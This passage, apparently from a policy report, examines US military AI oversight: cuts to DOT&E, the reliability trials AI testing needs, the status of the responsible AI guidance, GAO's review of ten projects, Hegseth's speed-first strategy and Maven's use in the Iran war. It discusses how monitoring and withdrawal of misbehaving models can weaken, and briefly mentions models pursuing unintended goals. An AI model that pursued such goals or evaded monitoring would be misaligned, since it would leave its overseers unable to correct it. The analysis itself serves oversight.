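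DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes left the list when their testing finished or when the department cancelled or merged them. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. The end of a support contract also cut off access to test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, held the data. CBS News reported that the institute's president had told staff that it had lost all its DOT&E tasks.

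Former officials objected at once. One told DefenseScoop that Hegseth had not explained who conducted the study or why the office needed exactly 30 civilians. They also questioned how the department would test AI and autonomous systems, and warned that a shortage of testers could slow programmes. Another former official, from Trump's side, doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could do everything the law required. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the reduction "dangerous" in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that the cost of faulty weapons would eventually far exceed the savings.

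In section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress then required the department to request enough money for the Director to meet the office's legal duties. It separately demanded a report on the effects of the cuts, which the department had not delivered by May 2026. In August, members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth for the analysis behind his $300 million figure. They also complained that all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from DOT&E's website by 31 July. Without the public copies, Congress can still receive the reports, but researchers and reporters lose the easiest way to check how a weapon performed.

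Some evidence supports the cuts. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, and it did not identify a faulty system that had reached troops because of the cuts. The main warnings come from staff who lost colleagues and gained work, but they are also best placed to see which programmes now get less attention. Auditors would also have little to find if nobody documented a fault.

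The annual report that followed does not settle the matter. DOT&E judged four of the 11 systems it could assess effective, against 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. The drop could be due to chance, since four or fewer out of 11 would turn up about one time in five even if the earlier success rate still held. The office lacked enough data for a full assessment in ten of its 28 system evaluations. Much of the work also predates the cuts, which came eight months into the fiscal year. DOT&E considered 16 of 26 test programmes adequate, a share close to its past record.

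DOT&E said in the report that it needed expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI, and that it would study the gaps left by recent workforce reductions. Carroll Quade, the Navy official whom Hegseth had chosen to lead the reorganisation, signed the report while performing the Director's duties without holding the title. An official in that position may lack a confirmed Director's protection against dismissal.

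### The manual for testing AI

In December 2024, DOT&E issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which gives guidance on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that the manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise, a model might pass by reproducing answers from its training data. The manual also calls for "data cards", which document a dataset's contents and origin.

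The manual appears to still be in force. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant who studied the services' AI purchasing, treated it as current in April 2026. But DOT&E had announced a month earlier that it would "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy and manuals, so anyone relying on a particular paragraph should first check the department's list of issuances. The Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive it as well. The manual's guidance on operational testing also does not help much with a commercial service that never gets an operational test.

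Testers increasingly build an assurance case, a structured argument from test results that a system is trustworthy enough for a defined set of uses. Courtney also found that each service decides for itself how many trials such a case needs and which statistical methods and adversarial tests count. If the Air Force certified an AI tool that predicts engine faults, the Navy could ignore that evidence and start again for its ship turbines. This wastes effort and leaves suppliers unsure what standard to meet. Congress ordered a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures. Outside statisticians could help by pressing that team to set common thresholds.

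### How many trials a reliability claim takes

If a system succeeds with probability R on each independent trial, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is Rⁿ. To show 99% reliability at 95% confidence with no failures, testers need enough trials that a system with only 99% reliability would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. That takes 299 trials, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

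| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Trials a day over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | About 1 |
| 99% | 299 | About 10 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 100 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | About 1,000 |

Each additional nine of reliability multiplies the number of trials needed by about ten. Testers can show 99% reliability despite one failure, but they need to allow for it in advance and run 473 trials. A test that allows no failures also rejects some good systems. A system that is 99.9% reliable would fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time.

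The last column matters because Hegseth's AI strategy expects suppliers' newest models to reach the department within 30 days of public release. Ten trials a day is enough only if testing starts on the first day and nobody needs time for planning or analysis. Courtney found that security authorisation alone commonly takes three to six months. Each new model also restarts the count, because a clean record for its predecessor is weak evidence about software that may behave differently. Testers who ran one field trial a day without a failure would have shown only about 90% reliability by the deadline.

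Whether a 99% success rate is enough depends on the job. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.2 million users asked one question a day, a model that answered 99% of them acceptably would still give 12,000 bad answers. Most would be harmless in routine office work, but a commander choosing targets would find the same error rate harder to accept.

### Why language-model trials count for less

A script can run far more than ten trials a day on a chatbot, asking it 3,000 questions in an afternoon. But the calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and tests of language models rarely meet either condition.

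Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and phrase each of them ten ways. If the ten versions always succeed or fail together, the 300 trials count as 30 independent ones, and 30 clean results support a claim of about 90% reliability instead of 99%. Real cases usually fall between complete agreement and independence. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions in each group and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55, which supports a claim of roughly 95%. Repeating exactly the same question adds even less, because it shows how much the answers vary by chance but reveals little about how the system would handle other questions.

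Users also bring tasks that the testers did not foresee. An enemy will search for wording that makes the model fail, so a fault that appears once in a thousand random prompts may appear almost every time after someone learns how to trigger it. The fielded model may also differ from the tested one, because a supplier can change a commercial service without changing its name. DOT&E named differences between tested and fielded systems as one reason some of its 2025 tests were inadequate. Scoring is harder too, because observers can see whether a missile hit its target, but they can't notice that an intelligence summary left out a vital fact unless they already know that fact.

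Testing is still useful. DOT&E favours using statistical design to choose test conditions, so that each trial provides more information than a random one would. Engineers can also make testing easier by limiting what the model can do. If separate software prevents an AI agent from sending messages outside the network, testers can examine that simple barrier instead of trying to predict every message the model might write. They still have to look for ways around the barrier, but that is a smaller problem.

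### What staged release and monitoring can replace

Releasing a model to a small group first makes the trials more representative, because the users and their tasks are real. A hundred people who each make 30 requests a day produce 3,000 uses a day, slightly more than are needed to support the 99.9% claim. Common faults should show up quickly, while the harm is still limited and the supplier can withdraw the model. DOT&E plans to use data from early operational use in its evaluations, and to work with industry on building diagnostics into software.

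Those uses count as trials only if somebody can tell which ones failed. If reviewers notice half of all failures, a model that fails once in 100 uses appears to fail once in 200. Showing 99% reliability then takes 598 uses with no noticed failures instead of 299. Reviewers may catch far fewer than half of failures when the wrong answers are fluent.

A staged release in peacetime also cannot show how a model performs under jamming or when an enemy plants false information. The early stages for weapons have to take place on a test range, because nobody can undo a strike on the wrong vehicle. Staged release cannot rule out rare disasters either. Ruling out a fault that occurs more than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without that fault, and a model may be obsolete before it accumulates them under similar conditions.

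Monitoring can show that a model has become worse, but someone must then be willing to withdraw it. The September instruction requires components to keep checking an AI capability's performance while it is in use, so the decision to withdraw a model will often fall to an organisation that already depends on it. A sponsor could make withdrawal more likely by agreeing before release which failures would suspend use, and by giving testers outside the programme access to the logs and authority to order a suspension.

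## Checking which responsible AI rules are still in force

The department's own guidance has encouraged this kind of monitoring since May 2021, when Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, signed a memorandum with six tenets for "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Under the tenets, teams should keep monitoring a system after they deploy it. Nobody has publicly repealed them, but when GAO asked officials from ten AI projects in 2025 whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use, three did not know.

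A rule can weaken without being repealed. The office that maintains it may lose its staff, or a new Secretary may keep its name but change what the name means. Both have happened to the department's guidance on responsible AI, so a document's continued circulation is weak evidence that anyone follows it.

### Form, owner, staff and duty

Four facts about a document show how far it can be relied on, and the first is its legal form. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, described the 2021 document as a memo and "not a department instruction", but said the department had signalled that its staff should carry it out.

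A rule's owner is the office that answers questions about it and keeps it up to date. For years it was hard to tell which office that was. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two of CDAO's founding documents were still drafts in June 2024, which left CDAO's duties unclear to the rest of the department. CDAO now has a charter directive that gives it the main responsibility for overseeing AI policy, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (Czyz's team, 14 October 2026).

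A rule's owner can do little without staff, so the number of people working on the rule matters as much as who owns it. The last thing to check is whether anyone must use the document. One way to find out is to ask whether a programme would miss an approval if its manager ignored the document, or whether nobody would notice.

| Document | Legal form | Owner and staff | Who must use it |
|---|---|---|---|
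| Ethical principles, February 2020 | Secretary's memorandum | CDAO; no dedicated staff | All AI work in theory; Directive 3000.09 applies them to weapons |
| Six tenets, May 2021 | Deputy Secretary's memorandum | CDAO, with a working council that has no charter | Military services and agencies, with no penalty for ignoring them |
| Implementation pathway, June 2022 | Strategy document | CDAO coordinates; services and agencies supply the staff | The offices named for each of 64 tasks |
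| Responsible AI Toolkit, November 2023 | Voluntary guidance | Responsible AI Division, with three of ten posts filled | Nobody |
| Generative AI policy and toolkit | A policy and separate guidance | The same division | Depends on the wording of the policy |

Secretary Mark Esper adopted the department's five AI principles in President Trump's first term. The first, "responsible", means that people must use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for what AI does. "Equitable" means that developers should take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" means that staff should understand how a system works and be able to audit its data and methods. "Reliable" means that each system needs well-defined uses, with testing inside those uses throughout its life. "Governable", the principle closest to what alignment researchers want, means that engineers should be able to detect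 unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Directive 3000.09 gives the principles their strongest legal basis. Its 2023 text requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with both the principles and the pathway. This gave the contents of a memorandum the force of a directive, but only for weapons. Readers can check whether the new version Trump has ordered keeps this requirement.

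Hicks's tenets turned the principles into areas of work: governance, troops' trust in their systems, the product life cycle, requirements checks, cooperation with allies and industry, and training. The pathway divided these into 64 tasks, which it calls lines of effort, and assigned each to an office. According to CDAO officials, one of the first tasks completed was appointing responsible AI leads in the services and agencies. Officials in those organizations had to find the people and expertise for their own tasks. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that CDAO's records showed 29 of the 64 tasks unfinished by April 2026, nearly four years after the pathway appeared.

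The guidance on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, came later. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief of Responsible AI, his division issued the department's policy on generative AI.

### One project taken through the toolkit

The toolkit is the most practical of these documents. It centres on an assessment called SHIELD, an acronym for its six steps: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect via continuous monitoring.

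Suppose an Air Force team is building software that marks military vehicles in drone video to show analysts where to look. The team starts by writing down the intended use, the relevant laws and principles, and what could go wrong. The training footage comes mostly from deserts, so the software might miss vehicles in snow. It might also mark a school bus as a troop carrier. In the second step, the team turns each worry into something it can measure. It might set a limit of 5% missed vehicles in winter footage and name the person who must act if the software exceeds it.

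The team then tries to fix the problem, perhaps by collecting footage from Alaska, and tests the software against the team's own limits. If the software still misses 12% of vehicles in snow, the team can gather more data or restrict the software to other terrain. It records the results and the reasons for its choice, so that a successor who wants to use the software in Norway will find the warning. After fielding, analysts keep checking a sample of the video by eye to see whether the miss rate is rising.

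This is sensible engineering, and a small team could do most of it without outside help. But the team sets its own limits and evaluates its own work. A manager who is short of time can set a limit of 15% or skip the exercise.

Officials also told GAO about obstacles that would stop a willing team. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the report, the Marine Corps said that responsible AI tools were unavailable in its classified environment, so the imaginary team could not use the toolkit there if its drone footage were classified. The Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A team that bought its vehicle detector might never learn that the training footage came from deserts, and so might not think to test it in snow. Advocates could ask CDAO to put the tools on classified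 networks and ask contracting officers to demand information about training data.

### What GAO found in ten projects

The Senate Armed Services Committee requested GAO's review in its report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill. The audit lasted from September 2024 to October 2026, so getting facts through a request to Congress can take two years.

GAO surveyed five services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps), three defence agencies and two commands, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. As of February 2026 the department had counted 378 AI projects, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. GAO did not choose the ten projects at random from that list, and it cautioned that they cannot show how widespread any finding is.

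EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest account of the answers. Six officials said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Seven expected continuous monitoring after deployment, and the other three did not know. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. KJZZ describes these requirements more loosely as not "aligned" with the tenets, which could allow a partial match.

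Other answers were better. Every organisation had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet. Nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. Czyz added that some projects were at an early stage, which might explain why an official did not yet know about monitoring.

GAO also examined the two bodies that are supposed to help, including the Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies exchange information. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials attributed to other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four organisations said they had problems during that gap that collaboration would have eased. The Joint Staff, for instance, had trouble coordinating work under the pathway. The council has since resumed meeting, but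 it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets.

From 2023, the Responsible AI Division was allowed to employ ten people, including one AI ethicist. In February 2026 it had three. CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured after its move under Michael. With 378 known projects, that is 126 per person, compared with 38 for a full team. The comparison is a little unfair, since the services and agencies are supposed to do most of the work. But the division also writes policy and leads the department's red-teaming of frontier models.

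GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the charter should cover the services and agencies as well as the division, partly because people interpret the guidance differently. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report.

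The department may agree to a GAO recommendation without carrying it out. In an earlier report, GAO recommended that CDAO assign someone to finish defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it sent a plan in which it accepted the recommendation and promised new guidance. The recommendation was still open in May 2026, and GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on it.

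### What ten projects can and cannot prove

Ten military AI projects are enough to show that a problem exists, because officials from at least four of them said their projects' requirements did not follow the tenets.

The ten projects GAO chose cannot show how common the problem is. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, finding the problem in four of the ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true share. About 60% of random samples of ten would also include no example of a fault that affects one project in 20. Choosing one project from each organisation distorts the picture further, because an organisation with a hundred projects counts no more than one with five.

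The respondents were describing their own work, and officials have little reason to volunteer that a project ignores the guidance. The answers of the four who did so are therefore probably more informative than those of the seven who promised monitoring. It is a good sign that six officials' offices had identified risks, because the first step of the toolkit calls for this. The four who had found none may have had safe projects, such as a tool for sorting documents, or may not have looked hard enough.

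The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, the day Feinberg moved CDAO under Michael. Its answers therefore cannot be the result of that move or of Hegseth's strategy the following January, and critics are wrong to use the report as evidence against the strategy. Asking the same ten questions again in 2027 would show much more about what the strategy did, and a committee could ask GAO to do so.

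### What Hegseth changed in January 2026

One paragraph of the Department of War's January strategy has a heading about clarifying "Responsible AI", which continues, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." Under it, Hegseth demanded that the models the department uses be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

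He then gave three orders. CDAO had 90 days to establish benchmarks for a model's objectivity, which would then be a main criterion in buying models. Michael's counterpart for acquisition had 180 days to put the "any lawful use" clause into contracts for AI services. CDAO must ensure that "all existing AI policy guidance" aligns with the memorandum. The last order has no deadline, and Hegseth did not name the principles, the tenets, the pathway or the toolkit.

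Esper's principles committed the department's own staff to testing AI systems, understanding them and being able to turn them off. Hegseth's new definition mainly concerns what suppliers may build into a model or forbid a customer to do with it. A programme could meet both definitions by testing a model thoroughly and buying it without usage limits.

Whether the old guidance needs rewriting therefore depends on the principle. Nothing in the paragraph conflicts with the ability to switch off a misbehaving system. The principle on bias is at greater risk. Unintended bias in a vehicle detector is an accuracy fault, and correcting it should satisfy Hegseth's wish for truthful models. But he opened the paragraph by declaring that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department, so a cautious manager may avoid the word "bias" in a plan. The problem for the principle on testing is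 elsewhere in the strategy, where Hegseth ordered staff to eliminate "blockers" and listed testing and certification among them.

Hegseth's supporters can fairly reply that responsible AI was always meant to speed adoption. In the 2022 pathway, too, the department presented it as a way to overcome hesitancy by building trust. The services also set up most of their oversight bodies with little central help, so a small central staff may be enough. The strongest evidence against this comes from the four organisations that ran into problems while the council was idle. Six of the ten organisations also told GAO that sharing tools and good practice would help them apply the tenets.

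### Repealed, unstaffed or renamed

No repeal of the five sets of guidance appears in the public record. The department has replaced such documents explicitly before, as when its 2023 data and AI strategy replaced its 2018 AI strategy. Amendments are harder to rule out, because Hegseth ordered that existing guidance be aligned, and CDAO could amend a document without announcing it. The Barrier Removal Board could apparently also waive any of the five. It is therefore safer to quote a dated copy and ask CDAO whether that version is current.

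Loss of staff has done more damage than any repeal. The damage also began earlier than many critics of Hegseth assume, at least for the council, which stopped meeting in late 2024, before Trump returned to office. The division's seven vacancies are harder to date, but the officials who expected them to continue cited the restructuring under Michael. A charter would cost almost nothing and could stop the council from lapsing again. Hiring seven people would show more commitment, because Michael would have to find the posts.

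Some of the responsible AI work continues under the name "assurance." Johnson's biography, which uses the Department of War name and so dates from September 2025 or later, describes him as the lead for both Responsible AI and AI Assurance. He also chairs a working group on AI assurance for the federal agencies' chief AI officers. CDAO's Policy Branch uses "policy sandboxes," in which officials from several agencies compare AI projects with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems. Another branch plans to collect lessons from the responsible AI tools and share them across the department. "Assurance" is probably a better term than "responsible AI" for advocates to use in meetings, since Hegseth has not redefined it.

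When President Biden took office in 2021, by contrast, his Democratic administration kept a Republican policy and gave it staff and a stronger legal form. Four months into his term, Hicks reaffirmed Esper's principles, then little more than a year old, and added the tenets. When the department closed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, CDAO took over its work, and the following year the department added the principles to Directive 3000.09.

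The second Trump administration began in a similar way. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported further work on the responsible AI toolkits, and Johnson's biography describes his toolkit as a focal point of the plan's section on secure design. Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" less than six months later. Officials who defend the principles can point out that Trump's own Secretary of Defense adopted them in Trump's first term, which makes them harder to dismiss as a leftover from Biden. They would still need staff with time to apply the principles.

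## Weighing the argument that slow adoption is the greater danger

Officials who want fewer checks on AI can accept that testing finds faults and still think it takes too long, because troops go without a useful tool during testing. Hegseth built his January 2026 AI strategy on this argument, and in some cases he is right.

### The argument at its strongest

American reviews of military AI do not slow rivals. In NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, Trump accuses competitors of deploying AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Militaries that buy slowly also suffer for it in war. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, told a House subcommittee in May that firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone is a losing equation. An army that takes two years to approve a cheaper defence keeps paying for the missiles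 in the meantime and sometimes runs out of them.

Software also improves through use. Project Maven began in 2017 to find threats in drone video. According to Stanley, its engineers learned that accurate models were not enough, because analysts still had to work with slides and eight disconnected screens. The team therefore placed engineers beside the troops to study how they worked and build tools to suit them. Longer laboratory testing could not have replaced that work. On this view, delaying a tool also delays the improvements that come from using it.

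The harm caused by delay is also easy to overlook in peacetime. If an AI tool mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, investigators can find out who approved it, but nobody investigates the reviewer when a patrol drives into an ambush that a tool still under review would have spotted. Reviewers therefore have a reason to test for too long, just as programme managers have a reason to test too little.

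### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but an AI researcher would read this as accepting models that may pursue goals their designers never intended.

But elsewhere in the same memorandum Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" to mean agreement with policy, as when he tells CDAO to make existing guidance match his orders. He may have meant only that offices should start work before all their plans agree, which is ordinary management advice, so critics who quote the sentence as a rejection of AI safety may be misreading it. A hurried programme manager could read it the same way, though, and Hegseth made no exception for weapons or for software that acts on its own.

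### How Hegseth turned the argument into orders

The strategy starts with seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which are meant to show the rest of the department how fast it should work.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents support battle management, from planning a campaign to striking targets |
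| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better simulations keep American forces ahead of enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence relies on changing pressure instead of fixed postures |
| GenAI.mil | Office work and general use | Three million staff get leading commercial models |
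| Enterprise Agents | Office work and general use | Teams learn to build and deploy agents quickly and securely |

Each project has a single accountable leader, and Feinberg and Michael see its progress every month. Users from the organisations due to take on a project had to give a first demonstration of it within six months. Every service, command and agency had to name at least three more projects to follow the same pattern, and CDAO ranks this wider group by speed and impact. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

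Hegseth told CDAO to measure how quickly projects deploy, how long their operating cycles take, how much people use them and what impact they have on missions. He did not ask for an error rate, but CDAO could count errors under mission impact, or add them to the monthly report without changing the strategy.

Hegseth also made a supplier's ability to meet the 30-day deadline for new models a primary criterion for buying them, although the deadline leaves little time for realistic trials.

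The Barrier Removal Board handles the remaining obstacles to adoption and can waive anything short of a statute. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" in a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters. He said that barriers in testing and contracting now count as "operational risks".

Treating delay as a risk is sensible, because officials can then estimate it and compare it with the risk of failure. But Hegseth gave the board power only to remove requirements, so it cannot add a test when haste looks more dangerous than delay. The strategy also does not require the board to publish its waivers or record which risk a waived test would have measured.

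The results so far are mixed. In his January speech, Hegseth promised that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil "later this month". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it arrived on 31 August, together with ChatGPT. The new orders did not prevent this delay, whatever its cause.

On 27 October Michael asked an advisory board to study what still hinders commercial AI on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* lists the subjects, which include security authorisations, network access and purchasing regulations. Cutting safety tests would not shorten the delays these cause. The case for speed is strongest against such delays, because they neither show whether a system works nor make it safer.

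### What Trump added in June

Trump organised NSPM-11 around four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the best models available without delay. "Adaptation" means fitting commercial or open-source AI to government uses and buying from several suppliers. Under "assurance", AI must be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested, and suppliers may not disable or materially change a system without the government's approval. Under "accountability", commanders and agency heads are responsible for lawful use and for respecting civil liberties.

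Several deadlines give the assurance pillar some substance. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects classified networks, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to jointly submit standard testing methods. A joint strategy on AI risk was due at the same time. Trump also asked for a plan for an AI test range, though only if Congress provides the money.

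These orders could help someone resisting a waiver. Hegseth listed testing among the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers", but the President outranks him and has told him to align department policy with NSPM-11. An official who wants to keep a test can argue that assurance requires it, though one who wants to drop it can cite the adoption pillar, since Trump did not say which pillar takes priority when they conflict. Outsiders cannot enforce either reading in court, because the memorandum creates no legal rights.

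Experts disagree about how much Trump's national security AI memo has changed policy. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" from President Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, which Trump rescinded. Both presidents made humans responsible for what military AI does. He questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the policy.

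Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the administration requires both speed and safeguards. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models with their makers' voluntary cooperation, but Trump wants national security agencies to do their own testing and put assurance into contracts. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements into law and pay for independent evaluation.

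The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's memorandum has no equivalent to the framework that came with Biden's. That framework banned certain uses, identified high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), by the staff of Small Wars Journal, argues that the administration assumes safety work can run alongside deployment instead of coming before it.

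Horowitz and EPIC are both right, because Horowitz compares principles and EPIC compares instructions. It is easier to prove that an official broke a ban on a named use than to prove that testing was not "rigorous". The new policy on AI in national security systems, which Trump also ordered within 90 days, could restore a list of banned and high-risk uses. Without such a list, Nguyen's joint requirements depend on the judgment of people whose superiors measure their speed.

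### When three months of testing pays

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new tool has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would cause a loss of 100, in units that combine lives, equipment and failed missions. Fielding it now carries an expected loss of 10. Three months of testing would cut the chance to 3% and the expected loss to 3, a reduction of 7. Delay is therefore the greater danger if each month without the tool causes an expected loss of more than 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3.

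Hegseth in effect claims that delay usually does more harm than imperfect alignment. That is probably true for a base under nightly drone attack. For software that sorts personnel files, a month's delay may do almost no harm, though a fault may not do much either. The strategy gives no estimate of these harms for any tool, so readers cannot check the general claim.

A shorter test is often better than either extreme. Testers tend to find common faults early, so suppose one month of testing cuts the chance of failure to 5%.

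| Choice | Expected loss from faults | Total if delay costs 2 a month | Total if delay costs 6 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Test for one month | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Test for three months | 3 | 9 | 21 |

If the harm from delay is 2 a month, the one-month test is the best choice. If it is 6 a month, the department should field the tool now. These results don't support a fixed rule, and they depend on an estimate that the sponsoring office will be tempted to inflate. It is reasonable to ask an official who cites the harm from delay for a figure and the evidence behind it.

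The calculation also includes only two options, waiting and fielding the tool. A small group could start using it while tests continue, which would reduce the harm from delay and might reveal faults that the testers missed.

### One model for more than a million users

Suppose GenAI.mil's 1.2 million users relied on a thousand separate tools, each with its own 10% chance of failing and a thousandth of the total loss at stake. About a hundred tools would fail, and the combined loss would nearly always be between 7% and 13% of the total. If everyone relied on one model with the same 10% chance of failing, the average loss would still be 10%, but there would be a 90% chance of no loss and a 10% chance of losing the full amount because all users had the same fault at once.

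Averages are a poor guide here because failures do more harm when they happen together. Units can cover for each other when a few tools break, but not when all of them break in the same week. An enemy who discovers the fault can also wait until the worst moment to exploit it. If these effects make the shared failure three times as bad, the loss rises from 100 to 300. Three months of testing then saves 21, so testing is worthwhile as long as each month of delay does less than 7 in harm.

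Supporters of speed can fairly answer that delay also does more harm when a million people are waiting, so the number of users alone doesn't decide between speed and testing. The reason to favour testing is that a tool's benefits add up person by person, while a failure that hits many users at once can do more harm than the same number of separate failures.

Buying from several suppliers, as Trump wants, is a partial remedy. Staff who can switch from Gemini to ChatGPT or Grok are less exposed to a fault in one model, but the models may share a weakness because companies train them in similar ways.

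### When rivals answer speed with speed

Suppose two rival forces each choose between testing for three months and fielding immediately, with the same risks as before. A force that fields first gains 3 a month at the other's expense until the other catches up. The table shows the result for the force choosing the row.

| | Rival tests for three months | Rival fields at once |
|---|---|---|
| Test for three months | −3 | −12 |
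| Field at once | −1 | −10 |

Each force does better by 2 if it fields at once, whatever its rival does, so both do, and each loses 10. If both had tested, each would have lost only 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Hegseth's rule that "speed wins" can be good advice for each side alone and still leave both worse off if both follow it.

A one-month test cuts the expected loss by 5 and gives a rival that fields at once an advantage of at most 3, so it beats immediate fielding whatever the rival does. Quick testing is worth more in a race than in peacetime, so an official who believes in the race has a reason to pay for more testers, ready-made scenarios and a test range. That makes Hegseth's cuts to DOT&E hard to justify by his own reasoning.

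The size of the advantage from fielding AI first is uncertain. Stanley warned Congress that China has invested an estimated $150–300 billion in the energy and computing behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated U.S. federal funding. That comparison leaves out private investment, which he put at more than $400 billion for American AI infrastructure in 2025. He also said American forces "excel at adoption and fielding" and that their adversaries must compete over the production of AI instead. If he is right, a month of testing gives up less of an advantage than talk of a race implies, and a shortage of power stations may matter more.

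### What the Iran war proves

Supporters of the strategy point to Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the system helped identify priority targets and choose the weapons. Anthropic's model Claude was part of the system, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

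Stanley credited Maven and the department's War Data Platform with the strikes on 13,000 targets that he reported in May. Maven's user numbers had grown fourfold, to over 50,000. He said targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", and later in the same statement that the time to synchronise targeting had fallen "from weeks to hours". These may be different steps, but he did not explain which one took seconds.

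This is good evidence that thousands of people can use military AI in a real war and that it makes their work faster, but weak evidence that the strikes were better. Stanley did not tell Congress how many targets were correctly identified, how many civilians died, or how many targets the same staff would have struck without the software. Any mistaken strikes would also add to the count. If, for illustration, one target in a hundred rested on an outdated record, 13,000 strikes would include 130 such errors. Stanley nevertheless told the subcommittee that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to expand it.

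### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base.

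The first explanations for the Minab school strike concerned old data. In March, people briefed on a preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) reported much the same from its own sources. Another early article, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited sources who rejected a link to AI. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

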